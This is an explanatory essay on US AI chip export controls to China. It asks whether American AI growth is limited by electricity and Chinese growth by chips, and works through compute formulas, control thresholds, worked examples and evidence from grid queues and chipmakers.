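# Chip export controls when US AI growth is limited by electricity and Chinese AI growth by chips

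## What do the export controls cover, and what does it mean to be limited by power or by chips?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In December 2024 it added the fast memory that such chips need. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes the rules, mainly on the grounds that advanced computing helps China's armed forces develop weapons and plan operations. The rules also affect civilian AI, because Chinese technology companies train and run civilian models on the same chips.

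The effect of the export controls depends partly on what else is scarce. By 2026, many people in the industry believed that American companies had too little electricity to run their chips, while Chinese companies had enough electricity but too few chips. Whether this is right depends on practical details of chips and data centers.

### What turns money into compute

Compute means the computing power available for training and running AI models. To add compute, a company buys accelerators (processors built for the arithmetic of AI), mounts them in servers, wires the servers together and houses them in a building with cooling and a large electricity supply. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computer load. A gigawatt is roughly the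 output of one large nuclear reactor. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of the cost, and the building, land and utility works account for the other $12 billion. Most of the money goes into hardware, but a company can't use the hardware until it is connected to power.

The chips in an AI data center draw less than half of the power the site needs. In Epoch AI's breakdown of a data center built around Nvidia's GB200 systems, the other parts of each server multiply the chips' draw by 1.53, network switches and management machines multiply it again by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs about 2,440 watts of supply at peak. About 1,740 of those watts reach the computers and are called IT power, and the rest is overhead. Across 96 large AI sites, Epoch AI counts 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6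 gigawatts in total, so the same campus can look about 30 percent bigger if its owner announces total power instead of IT power.

There is also a delay between buying a chip and using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, is meant to count chips that are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. If a country had more chips than it could power, the surplus would appear in sales figures but not in figures for working data centers.

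### The parts of an AI chip and who makes them

An "AI chip" is a package of several pieces of silicon. Epoch AI describes the parts in a comparison of Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The logic die does the arithmetic. Manufacturers cannot make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimeters, so its speed depends heavily on how densely they can pack transistors into that area. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sits next to the logic die and is made of ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another. Thousands of fine wires connect the stacks to the logic die through an interposer, a layer of silicon beneath both. Assembling these parts is called packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell generation combines two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package.

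For some work, a chip's memory matters as much as its processing speed. To generate an answer, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. Processing the user's prompt depends less on memory speed. Huawei seems to have planned its Ascend 950 around this difference. Epoch AI thinks that one version handles prompts using slower memory that is easier to get, which saves the scarce HBM for a version that generates answers.

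Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the logic dies and packages them. Three companies dominate the supply of HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend chips, SMIC makes logic dies, and CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer, has begun to produce HBM alongside a smaller firm, XMC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

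The two supply chains were less separate than this suggests. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) also describes Huawei as dependent on imported dies and memory until the United States tightened its rules. A "Chinese chip" may be Chinese only in its design, so controls on components matter as well as controls on finished products.

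### What the rules restrict

The controls have three targets: finished chips, HBM and chipmaking machines.

The restriction on finished chips acts on China's imports, above all of Nvidia's products. It dates from October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced the first rules. To decide which chips were too fast, the bureau needed a measure of speed, and the one it uses now goes by the name of total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

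TPP = 2 × MAC × b

Here MAC is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Chips work at several bit lengths, and the rule uses the highest TPP among them. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, well above the 2022 threshold of 4,800.

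A chip fell under that first rule only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, close copies of its restricted chips with slower links, which it could legally sell in China. The bureau closed this route on October 17, 2023, by dropping the link-speed test and adding one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, a data-center chip now needed a full license if its TPP reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a logic die area of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7, so it is restricted. If the area were 800 square millimeters,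 the density would be 2.5 and the chip would not be restricted. The test therefore covers small modern chips, which a buyer could otherwise use in larger numbers, but not old ones.

The 2023 rules also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad and made more firms subject to an existing limit on sending advanced chip designs to foreign manufacturers such as TSMC. They did not stop Chinese companies from renting time on chips in other countries, a practice known as remote access.

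The bureau announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). They cover the memory that Huawei and other Chinese designers place beside their own processors. HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the chip rules instead. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the HBM controls first among the package's eight major actions.

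The restriction on chipmaking machines limits how dense a logic die SMIC can make and how much advanced memory CXMT can make within China. The bureau introduced it in 2022 and widened it in 2023 and again in 2024, when it added 24 types of equipment and three types of software. The original rule covered plants making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometers and below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometers or less, and storage chips with at least 128 layers. Suppliers could expect to be refused a license to sell to Chinese-owned plants of this kind. Lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, matter most for logic. Without the advanced ones, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC at the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process until at least the end of the decade.

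Washington changed the terms for finished chips several times in 2025 and 2026, but these three targets are still the frame of the policy.

### How to count compute

Chips differ so much in speed that computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than number of chips. One H100e is the on-paper speed of one Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), Nvidia's B300 is about 3.4 H100e and Huawei's Ascend 950 is about 0.5.

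Epoch AI calculates the unit in two ways. Its data on chip sales and data centers use 8-bit speed, while its comparison of Huawei with Nvidia uses TPP, which gives a higher score to chips that are unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic. Neither method accounts for memory or software. Nvidia's software is much more mature than Huawei's, so the unit probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform relative to Nvidia's.

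Performance per watt is the compute that a chip or data center delivers for each unit of power. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, holds an estimated 1,112,000 H100e on 946 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 1,180 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, or about 480 per megawatt. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI based its compute figure for Horinger partly on the known efficiency of the chips it believes are there, so the per-megawatt figure is partly assumed.

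### Power-bound and chip-bound

With these units, the two kinds of shortage fit into one line:

usable compute = the smaller of (chips × H100e per chip) and (IT power × H100e per megawatt)

A company's computing capacity is limited by whichever runs out first, power or chips, and adding more of the other doesn't help. Suppose a company has 100 megawatts of IT power and each chip, with its share of the server and network, uses 2 kilowatts. The site can run 50,000 chips. If the company owns 60,000, it is power-bound and 10,000 chips go unused. If it owns 40,000, it is chip-bound and has 20 megawatts to spare. Fortune (2026) reported what looks like a power-bound case in Santa Clara, California, where two large data centers may stand empty for years because they can't get enough electricity.

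"Power-bound" means only that more chips *of the same kind* would not help the company; better chips still would. If it replaces its stock with chips that do twice the work on the same 2 kilowatts, its compute doubles with no extra power.

It is harder to classify a country as limited by power or by chips than a company, because one firm may be waiting for a grid connection while its rival has power and is waiting for Nvidia chips.

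### The common account

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk gave a well-known version of the claim that electricity limits US AI growth. He called electrical power the limiting factor for AI deployment and predicted that, perhaps within the year, the industry would be making "more chips than we can turn on". He made an exception for China (Asia Times, 2026).

Rui Ma covers the issue from the investors' side in *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, which includes a translation of a November 2025 article by Weijin Research. The article contrasts the US shortage of power with China's difficulty in turning power into compute. Ma adds an estimate from the bank Macquarie that, through 2030, Chinese AI will need power equal to only 1 to 5 percent of what China added in the past five years, compared with 50 to 70 percent for the United States.

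The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* is probably the most complete version of the argument that power limits the United States and chips limit China. America has the money and the chips, it argues, but in the grid region that serves northern Virginia's data centers, the time from application to operation rose from under two years in 2008 to more than eight in 2025. China has about 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity, two and a half times the American total, and a company there could in principle build a 100-megawatt campus within a year. But it could not fill the campus with chips, because CXMT produced only enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025 for about 250,000 Ascend 910C chips. On this view, neither country can overcome its limit by adding more of what it already has. The eight-year figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures the wait for new power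 plants, and a data center joining the grid as a customer goes through a different process.

The account bundles together several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

- American companies own chips that they cannot power. Musk was making a forecast, and a forecast is not a count of idle chips.
- What America lacks is electricity as such. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is only about 5 percent of the country's average generation. The difficulty may lie in connecting particular sites quickly, which money can sometimes solve.
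- China's spare electricity is ready to become compute. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* disputes this and describes Chinese computing capacity as overbuilt and underused. An empty rack can mean a lack of customers as well as a lack of chips.
- China has too few chips. Weijin Research puts the trouble mainly in their poor efficiency, and if that is right, cheap electricity could make up for some of it.
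- American controls are the cause. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported that officials from Alibaba, Tencent and the AI developer Zhipu blamed the controls for holding back innovation. One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful foreign chips, in which case part of the obstacle is Chinese policy.
- A chip sold to China costs American companies nothing, because they could not have switched it on. This needs the first claim to be true of the particular chips on sale, and of the companies that would otherwise have bought them.
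- Both shortages will last. American companies are building power supplies and CXMT is expanding its HBM production, so the account could be accurate for 2026 and wrong two years later.

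## Why does it matter for export controls which input runs short first?

Export controls limit how many chips China can get and how good they are. How much computing power China loses as a result depends on whether its data centers have spare electricity to run more chips. How much the United States would lose by relaxing the controls depends partly on whether American companies already have chips they can't power.

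If all of a country's chips are alike, its usable compute, like a company's, equals the performance per chip times the number of chips it owns or the number it can power, whichever is smaller. In the examples below, a chip's power draw includes its share of the power used by servers, networking and cooling.

### What one more chip is worth

| Addition | Gain to a power-bound country | Gain to a chip-bound country |
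|---|---|---|
| One more chip of the same kind | Nothing | The chip's full performance |
| One more gigawatt | The output of all the chips that a gigawatt can run | Nothing |
| A better chip in place of an old one | Only the improvement in performance per watt | The whole improvement in performance per chip |

Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as the old one and draws twice the power. A country limited by electricity can't increase its total computing output by switching to the new chip, because each one uses as much power as two old chips. A country limited by chips gets twice the output from each chip it replaces, using spare electricity.

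This is also why weak chips hurt the two countries differently. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, and that the larger cluster would use more energy. If China's AI growth is limited by chips, getting the additional 200,000 chips would be harder than supplying the extra energy.

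### The cost to American labs and the cost to the American lead

The numbers in this example are invented. The United States has 20 gigawatts of power for AI and 25 million chips, each of which provides 1 unit of compute and draws 1 kilowatt. It can power only 20 million of them, which gives it 20 million units of compute and leaves 5 million chips idle. China has 10 gigawatts and 2 million chips, each of which provides 0.5 units and draws 1.5 kilowatts. It can run all of them on 3 gigawatts, for a total of 1 million units. The United States therefore has 20 times as much usable compute as China.

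Now the American owners sell their 5 million idle chips to China. The chips need 5 gigawatts and China has 7 to spare, so it can run them all. Chinese compute rises from 1 million units to 6 million. American compute stays at 20 million because the chips sold were idle, so the American lead falls from 20 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1.

Chip sales to China affect American labs' compute and the American lead differently, though people who argue about the sales often treat the two effects as one. The labs lose compute only if Americans would have run the chips, while the effect on the lead depends mostly on whether China can run them. If the United States had 25 gigawatts, it could run all its chips, and its lead would start at 25 to 1. Selling 5 million chips would then cut American labs' compute by a fifth, and the lead would again end at 3.3 to 1. If the same chips were destroyed instead, the lead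 would fall only to 20 to 1, so nearly all the damage to the lead comes from China's gain. Even if American companies could not have powered the chips they sell, that answers only the smaller part of the objection to selling them.

Published estimates suggest that chip exports would shrink the US lead in new AI compute. The Washington think tank IFP, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. Unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200, a memory-heavy version of the H100, would cut this to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how far American companies use 4-bit arithmetic. Adamson, Khan and colleagues, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, estimated that exporting the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, would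 cut the US advantage from 31 times to under 4. These figures cover only one year's new chips, not those already installed, and they don't show how many of the American chips would have power. They also assume that China's AI growth is limited by chips. IFP reasons that Chinese factories can't meet Chinese demand, so imported chips would add to Huawei's output instead of replacing it.

Measured as an absolute gap instead of a ratio, the lead in the example shrinks from 19 million units to 14 million, a loss of about a quarter, which sounds much milder. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* uses the absolute gap, and treats the controls as half of a strategy, with industrial policy at home and partnerships abroad as the other half. For some purposes neither measure is quite right. Dylan Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, says that the AI developer Anthropic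 had gigawatts in all but used less than 200 megawatts, for about two months, for the main training run of its Mythos model. A country that can spare that much efficient computing power can attempt such a run whether it is behind by 5 to 1 or by 20 to 1. The ratio probably matters more for how many experiments a country can run and how many customers it can serve.

American policy has moved between these ideas. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) instead proposes a fixed ratio. It also describes a stricter plan from John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, to allow exports only while American data-center compute is at least ten times China's. In the example, this rule would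 let the United States sell 1 million of its 5 million idle chips, which would bring China to its limit of 2 million units.

The result changes if officials count chips owned instead of chips running, as AI Frontiers does when it defines a country's compute by its stock of processors. The American total then starts at 25 million chips, the rule permits sales of almost 1.4 million, and the lead in usable compute ends at about 8.5 to 1. A rule based on ratios would therefore have to specify whether it counts chips that have no power.

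### How the lead changes over time

The same formula shows how fast compute grows. In a power-bound country, compute grows by the growth in power times the gain in performance per watt. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* proposes this as the rule for the whole coming period of AI, and includes gains from software and networking in performance per watt. In a chip-bound country, compute grows by the growth in the number of chips times the gain in performance per chip, and performance per watt is not a factor.

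Take a second invented example. American power for AI grows 1.3 times a year and performance per watt 1.4 times, so American compute grows 1.82 times. Chinese chip numbers grow 1.6 times and each chip improves 1.3 times, so Chinese compute grows 2.08 times. The American lead shrinks by an eighth each year and halves in about five years, from 20 to 1 to roughly 10 to 1. Fairly small changes in the rates reverse this:

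| US power growth | US gain per watt | Growth in Chinese chip numbers | Chinese gain per chip | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Halves in about 5 years |
| 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | Halves in about 2 years |
| 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | Does not change |
| 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Doubles in about 4.5 years |
| 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Doubles in about 9 years |

The efficiency figure of 1.4 is realistic. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40 percent a year. It also finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a doubling time of ten months for the largest data center's power. Together, these rates imply that compute per watt grows by a factor of about 1.43 each year.

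Other measurements give a higher figure. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of the best Nvidia chip of each year from 2007 to 2025 rose by about 69 percent a year per chip and 55 percent per watt. Performance per chip grew faster because each chip's power draw also rose, by 8.6 percent a year. A buyer limited by power therefore gains less from each new generation of these chips than a buyer limited by chips. The choice of efficiency series can strongly affect a forecast of the lead. If American efficiency grows at 55 percent a year instead of 40, and nothing else in the example changes, the lead takes more than twenty years to halve instead of five.

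Fast growth in Chinese chip numbers also doesn't guarantee that China catches up. A forecast from the Council on Foreign Relations generously assumes that Huawei will make five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025. Huawei's output would still fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power to 2 percent, because Nvidia's output would grow faster. The forecast compares production, however. If electricity limited US growth, the country's usable compute would grow more slowly than Nvidia's shipments, and the forecast would overstate the American gain.

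The scarce input is the one with the smallest amount available relative to need, whatever its growth rate. A teaching calculator from Stanford University instead treats the slowest-growing input as the limit. Its default settings have chip production growing 45 percent a year, network speed 35, memory speed 28 and energy 15, so it shows compute growing 15 percent, limited by energy. In the first example, however, China uses only 3 of its 10 gigawatts. If its chip numbers grew 45 percent a year and its power 15 percent, chips would remain the limit for about five years. The calculator also leaves out gains in performance per watt, which let compute grow faster than energy. Its makers call it a toy and warn that its inputs are not really independent.

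### Where the formula breaks down

In practice, countries own a mixture of old and new chips. A company limited by electricity can replace old chips with more efficient ones, so new chips are valuable to it even when it has no spare power. Patel puts the latest chips at three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* says that a new generation can bring in five times the revenue or more from the same power, though NVIDIA has an interest in making this claim because it sells the chips.

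The chips left idle in a power-bound country would tend to be its older ones. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), yet Nvidia reported that the ones already installed were fully in use. This pattern is consistent with a power shortage, in which companies would keep running old chips that already have a power connection but would not give new connections to old chips. Companies that found the newer chips better value would behave the same way, so the sales figures can't show which limit applies.

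Companies can also run more chips by giving each one less power. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), of the company Emerald AI, did 131 language-model training runs on Nvidia H200s, with the chips capped at different levels between 200 and 700 watts. They divided the percentage cut in power by the percentage loss in training speed, so a result of 2 means that a 20 percent power cut slows training by 10 percent. The results ranged from 1.10 to 2.67, which means every job lost proportionally less speed than power. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters at every step, and 2.10 for fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them.

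A power-capped H200 slows its arithmetic but keeps its memory running at nearly full speed, so jobs that spend much of their time waiting for memory lose less speed. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in a matrix-multiplication test on H100s and H200s. Performance rose steeply between 200 and 400 watts, but above 500 watts each further step added only about 10 percent.

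In the first invented example, the United States could run all 25 million chips at 0.8 kilowatts instead of 20 million at 1 kilowatt. If the whole 1 kilowatt could be reduced the way the H200's own draw can, American compute would rise from 20 million units to about 21 million on dense models and 22.6 million on more flexible jobs. Those estimates are too optimistic, because Colangelo and colleagues measured only the chips, and the servers and switches around them use power too. If that equipment kept drawing the same amount, in the proportions Epoch AI gives for a GB200 site, each chip would have to cut its own power by about 35 percent. Compute on dense models would then fall to about 18 million units, so it would be better to leave the 5 million chips idle, and compute on flexible jobs would rise only slightly, to 20.8 million. Nvidia says its power-management system can fit up to 30 percent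 more chips into the same supply, but compute would rise by less than that because each chip runs more slowly. Idle chips are therefore worth something to a country limited by power, but usually much less than they would be worth to China.

The formula also treats each country in isolation. American companies can put chips in other countries that have electricity, so they have other choices besides storing idle chips or selling them to China. The think tank CEPA reports that when Washington considered letting the United Arab Emirates import at least 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, officials focused on where the computing capacity would be, who would run it and what obligations would come with it. Chinese companies also build abroad. Patel says that many of the Nvidia chips they buy end up in Malaysia or other countries, where they don't depend on China's power supply. The two countries'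 chip supplies are also linked, since a chip made for China may use factory capacity that would otherwise have made one for an American buyer.

Money can also run out before chips or power do. Patel expects companies to invest about $2 trillion in AI infrastructure in 2027 while the leading labs earn hundreds of billions, which means that much of the construction depends on outside financing. A company short of money cares about performance per dollar. IFP estimates that the H200 delivers about 70 percent as much training performance per dollar as Nvidia's newer B300, using 8-bit arithmetic. At a modest discount, an American company short of money might want H200s, even though a company short of power would turn them down.

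### When China would stop being chip-bound

The controls have their full effect only while a shortage of chips limits Chinese compute, because each blocked chip then reduces that compute by the chip's full performance. In the first example, China's 10 gigawatts can run about 6.7 million of its own chips, which would produce 3.3 million units and leave the US with a 6 to 1 lead. Once China has that many chips, another of the same kind would add nothing, wherever it came from, so blocking it would not reduce Chinese compute. The same would be true if Chinese companies ran out of money or customers first.

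China could reach this point sooner than its growth rate suggests. In the growth example, the number of Chinese chips rises 60 percent a year. If each chip still draws 1.5 kilowatts, they would use up the 10 gigawatts in about two and a half years. For the American lead to halve in five years as calculated, China would have to expand its power for AI to more than 30 gigawatts by then.

Controls on chip quality would still matter once electricity replaced chips as China's limit. The American chips in the example do three times as much work per kilowatt as the Chinese ones, so China could triple its compute on the same electricity if it could import them freely. Without American chips, it could still triple its compute by tripling its power supply and building enough of its own chips to use it. The controls would then make Chinese computing more expensive without capping it. CSIS's essay on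 Watt's Law describes this as a change from "hard stops" to "cost taxes". In the example, China would need twice as many chips and three times as much electricity for the same amount of compute.

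## Is American AI growth really limited by electricity?

Most of the evidence that electricity limits American AI comes from long waits for grid connections and delayed building projects. Neither is conclusive, because a company can wait three years for a connection and still not have enough chips when it gets power.

### How to tell which input is short

The clearest sign is idle equipment, either chips in storage or finished buildings with power but too few chips. Profits, orders and the treatment of old chips give further signs:

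| Sign | If power is short | If chips are short |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Some wait in storage | They go straight into servers |
| Connected buildings | They fill at once | They wait for chips |
| Unusual profits | Go to owners of connected sites and makers of power equipment | Go to makers of chips and memory |
| Chip orders | Buyers postpone deliveries | Buyers want more than factories can make |
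| Older chips | Owners swap them for new ones that do more per watt | Owners keep them running |

Idle chips are an unreliable sign of a power shortage, because companies try hard to avoid having them. If the $26 billion of servers and networking for one gigawatt lasts five years, leaving it in storage for a year wastes about $5 billion. Amazon usually buys servers and network equipment only "a few months" before a data center opens, according to *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026). A company that plans this way could be short of power for years without having idle chips, because it would order fewer.

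We also can't tell from high rents for computing time whether electricity or chips are scarce. Customers rent chips that already have power, so a shortage of either raises the rent. Bryant reports that SpaceX is renting out capacity at extremely high rates, but SpaceX is supplying both the chips and the power.

### The evidence for a power shortage

The best-known statement about idle chips came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that Microsoft's problem was chips in inventory that it could not plug in. He did not say how many. He described a shortage of finished buildings with power, which can result from slow construction as well as slow grid connections.

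CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, written the same year, extends the claim to hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) in general, arguing that they cannot get enough electricity to run the chips they already own. It does not name any companies or give a count.

Bryant reports that Morgan Stanley analysts forecast that through 2028 American developers will have about a third less electricity than they would need to run the chips the bank expects chipmakers to sell. The gap would be smaller if factories made fewer chips than that. Companies could also close part of it by replacing old chips with new ones in buildings already connected to the grid. The energy research firm BloombergNEF has pointed to this option, though it would mean spending even more on chips.

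The delays in connecting to the grid are better documented. Before a power plant or a large new user can connect, the grid operator models how it would change power flows at peak demand and identifies which parts of the network need upgrades. The applicant then sees the bill and decides whether to proceed. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

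Much of the delay comes from how the queue works. Joining costs almost nothing and operators take requests in order of arrival, so developers file speculative requests, or several for the same project. Applicants have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat the studies for projects further back, because those studies were based on upgrades that nobody will now build.

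The 55-month figure is again for power plants. The queue for data centers is also long, but it is hard to interpret. In October 2025, requests to connect data centers to ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, totaled 143.5 gigawatts, while the highest demand ERCOT had ever met was 85.9 gigawatts. Works in Progress describes the backlogs as mostly phantom projects. CSIS gives waits of up to seven years for data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, but the longest wait in a very crowded place is weak evidence of the typical wait.

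Power equipment is also slow to arrive. Kennedy (2026) writes in *Power Is the First AI Policy* that transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to one that a site can use, take four or five years to deliver, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI building boom. He also writes that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, which he blames on power equipment. He gives no source for either figure.

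Other 2026 estimates of the shortfall are similar in size but attribute it to a wider range of causes. Bryant reports that the market research firm Currence found that half of the large data center projects announced for the year had not broken ground. The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a digest of press coverage, reports that Goldman Sachs expects perhaps only half of planned capacity to be built in the near term. It lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, grid limits, slow permits and local opposition among the causes. First-time developers account for almost half of the planned American capacity, so some of the missing projects may never have been realistic. A cancelled project also doesn't necessarily leave chips idle, because chips the developer had not yet bought go to other buyers.

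### Epoch AI's case against a serious power limit

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) gives the fullest argument that electricity will not slow American AI much. The US power supply has barely grown for decades, while China's has soared. Epoch AI thinks US supply grew slowly mostly because Americans didn't need more power, not because regulation prevented them from building, as is commonly believed. If regulation had kept supply from meeting growing demand, electricity would have become more expensive, but its price after inflation hardly changed in twenty years.

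AI has ended that long period of flat demand. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 30 to 80 gigawatts by 2030, and it tests its argument against a higher figure of 100 gigawatts, about 10 percent of the country's peak capacity. Supplying that much within four or five years would require growth of 2 to 3 percent a year, which the United States has not seen since roughly the 1980s.

The main argument that electricity does not really limit American AI growth is that the chips in a leading AI data center cost about ten times as much as the power. Suppose a company spends $10 on chips for every $1 on power. If the price of power triples, the total rises from $11 to $13, or by 18 percent. A company willing to spend $11 will probably spend $13 if the alternative is to wait.

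This willingness to pay makes it possible to use sources of power that most factories would find too expensive. Epoch AI finds that gas turbines, solar panels with batteries, and demand response (cutting a site's draw at peak hours) could together probably supply the 100 gigawatts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already paid for such power in Memphis. When its data center opened there in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site, according to Works in Progress.

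A large training run may need 4 to 16 gigawatts in one place by 2030, which is harder to supply than the same load spread around the country. But Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Oracle found several sites for gigawatt-scale data centers within roughly a year, and that developers can split a run between locations. It concludes that power problems will add months, not years, to construction times. It thinks executives complain about power partly because the difficulties are real and partly because they want to pay less for it.

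The argument about past prices is weaker than the argument about cost. Flat prices show that Americans needed little new power before, but not that suppliers can add it quickly now. Some prices have since jumped. In PJM, the largest American grid, suppliers paid $14.7 billion at a 2025 auction to secure enough generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier.

Spending more also doesn't always get a data center power sooner. Companies generally can't pay to move up the grid queue, which is why Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster one. Generating power on site avoids the queue but requires fuel. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve Project Jupiter, a data center that Oracle plans to occupy. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, which can protect a company from the costs of delays outside its control (The Week), but it has told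 investors that the project is on track.

### What CSIS and Epoch AI disagree about

CSIS calls electricity the binding constraint on American computing, while Epoch AI doubts that electricity will slow AI substantially. The two agree on more than these positions suggest.

Both accept that stagnant demand allowed the power supply to stagnate. CSIS adds that the country has lost reliable capacity. Total rated generating capacity has grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, to 1,318, but wind and solar farms have replaced coal plants, and grid planners can count on them less when demand peaks. PJM counts a gigawatt of coal as 0.84 gigawatts and a gigawatt of solar as 0.13, so replacing one gigawatt of coal takes about 6.5 gigawatts of solar.

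CSIS concludes from this that the country has effectively no spare capacity, while Epoch AI writes that the grid has abundant power to spare most of the time. Both can be right, because CSIS is describing the few hours when demand peaks and Epoch AI is describing the rest. Much more power is therefore available to a data center that can cut back during those peak hours, such as in a heatwave, than to one that needs full power throughout.

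CSIS and Epoch AI both cite xAI's turbines in Memphis, CSIS to show how highly developers value quick power and Epoch AI to show that a determined company can get it. The seven-year waits in Virginia don't contradict Epoch AI's estimate of "months" either, because seven years is the longest wait for a grid connection, and Epoch AI is estimating the delay that remains after companies have gone elsewhere or built their own supply. CSIS itself reports that developers are taking training centers to places with faster access to power, and that Louisiana and Mississippi have attracted sites of several gigawatts.

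CSIS treats access to advanced chips as a secondary concern because hyperscalers can't power the chips they already have. In its essay on Watt's Law, CSIS argues that power, not silicon, sets the upper limit on how fast companies can add compute. Epoch AI instead thinks the decisive question is how much companies are willing to spend.

They also disagree about whether a delay of some months is serious. The Watt's Law essay concedes that markets can ease such shortages over time, but argues that countries competing with each other rarely have that time. This argument has some merit, because the compute of the largest data center has doubled about every seven months. A developer whose site opens seven months late therefore has half the compute it would otherwise have had on that date. If the delay stays at seven months, however, its compute still grows as fast as before. Limited power would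 slow the growth rate only if each new site took longer to connect than the last.

### The shortage of chips in 2026

Chipmakers' statements from 2026 suggest that chips are more than a secondary concern. In January, an analyst asked C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, whether the company considered the electricity supply when planning new factories. Wei had asked the cloud companies the same question, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). They told him they had started work on power five or six years earlier and TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck.

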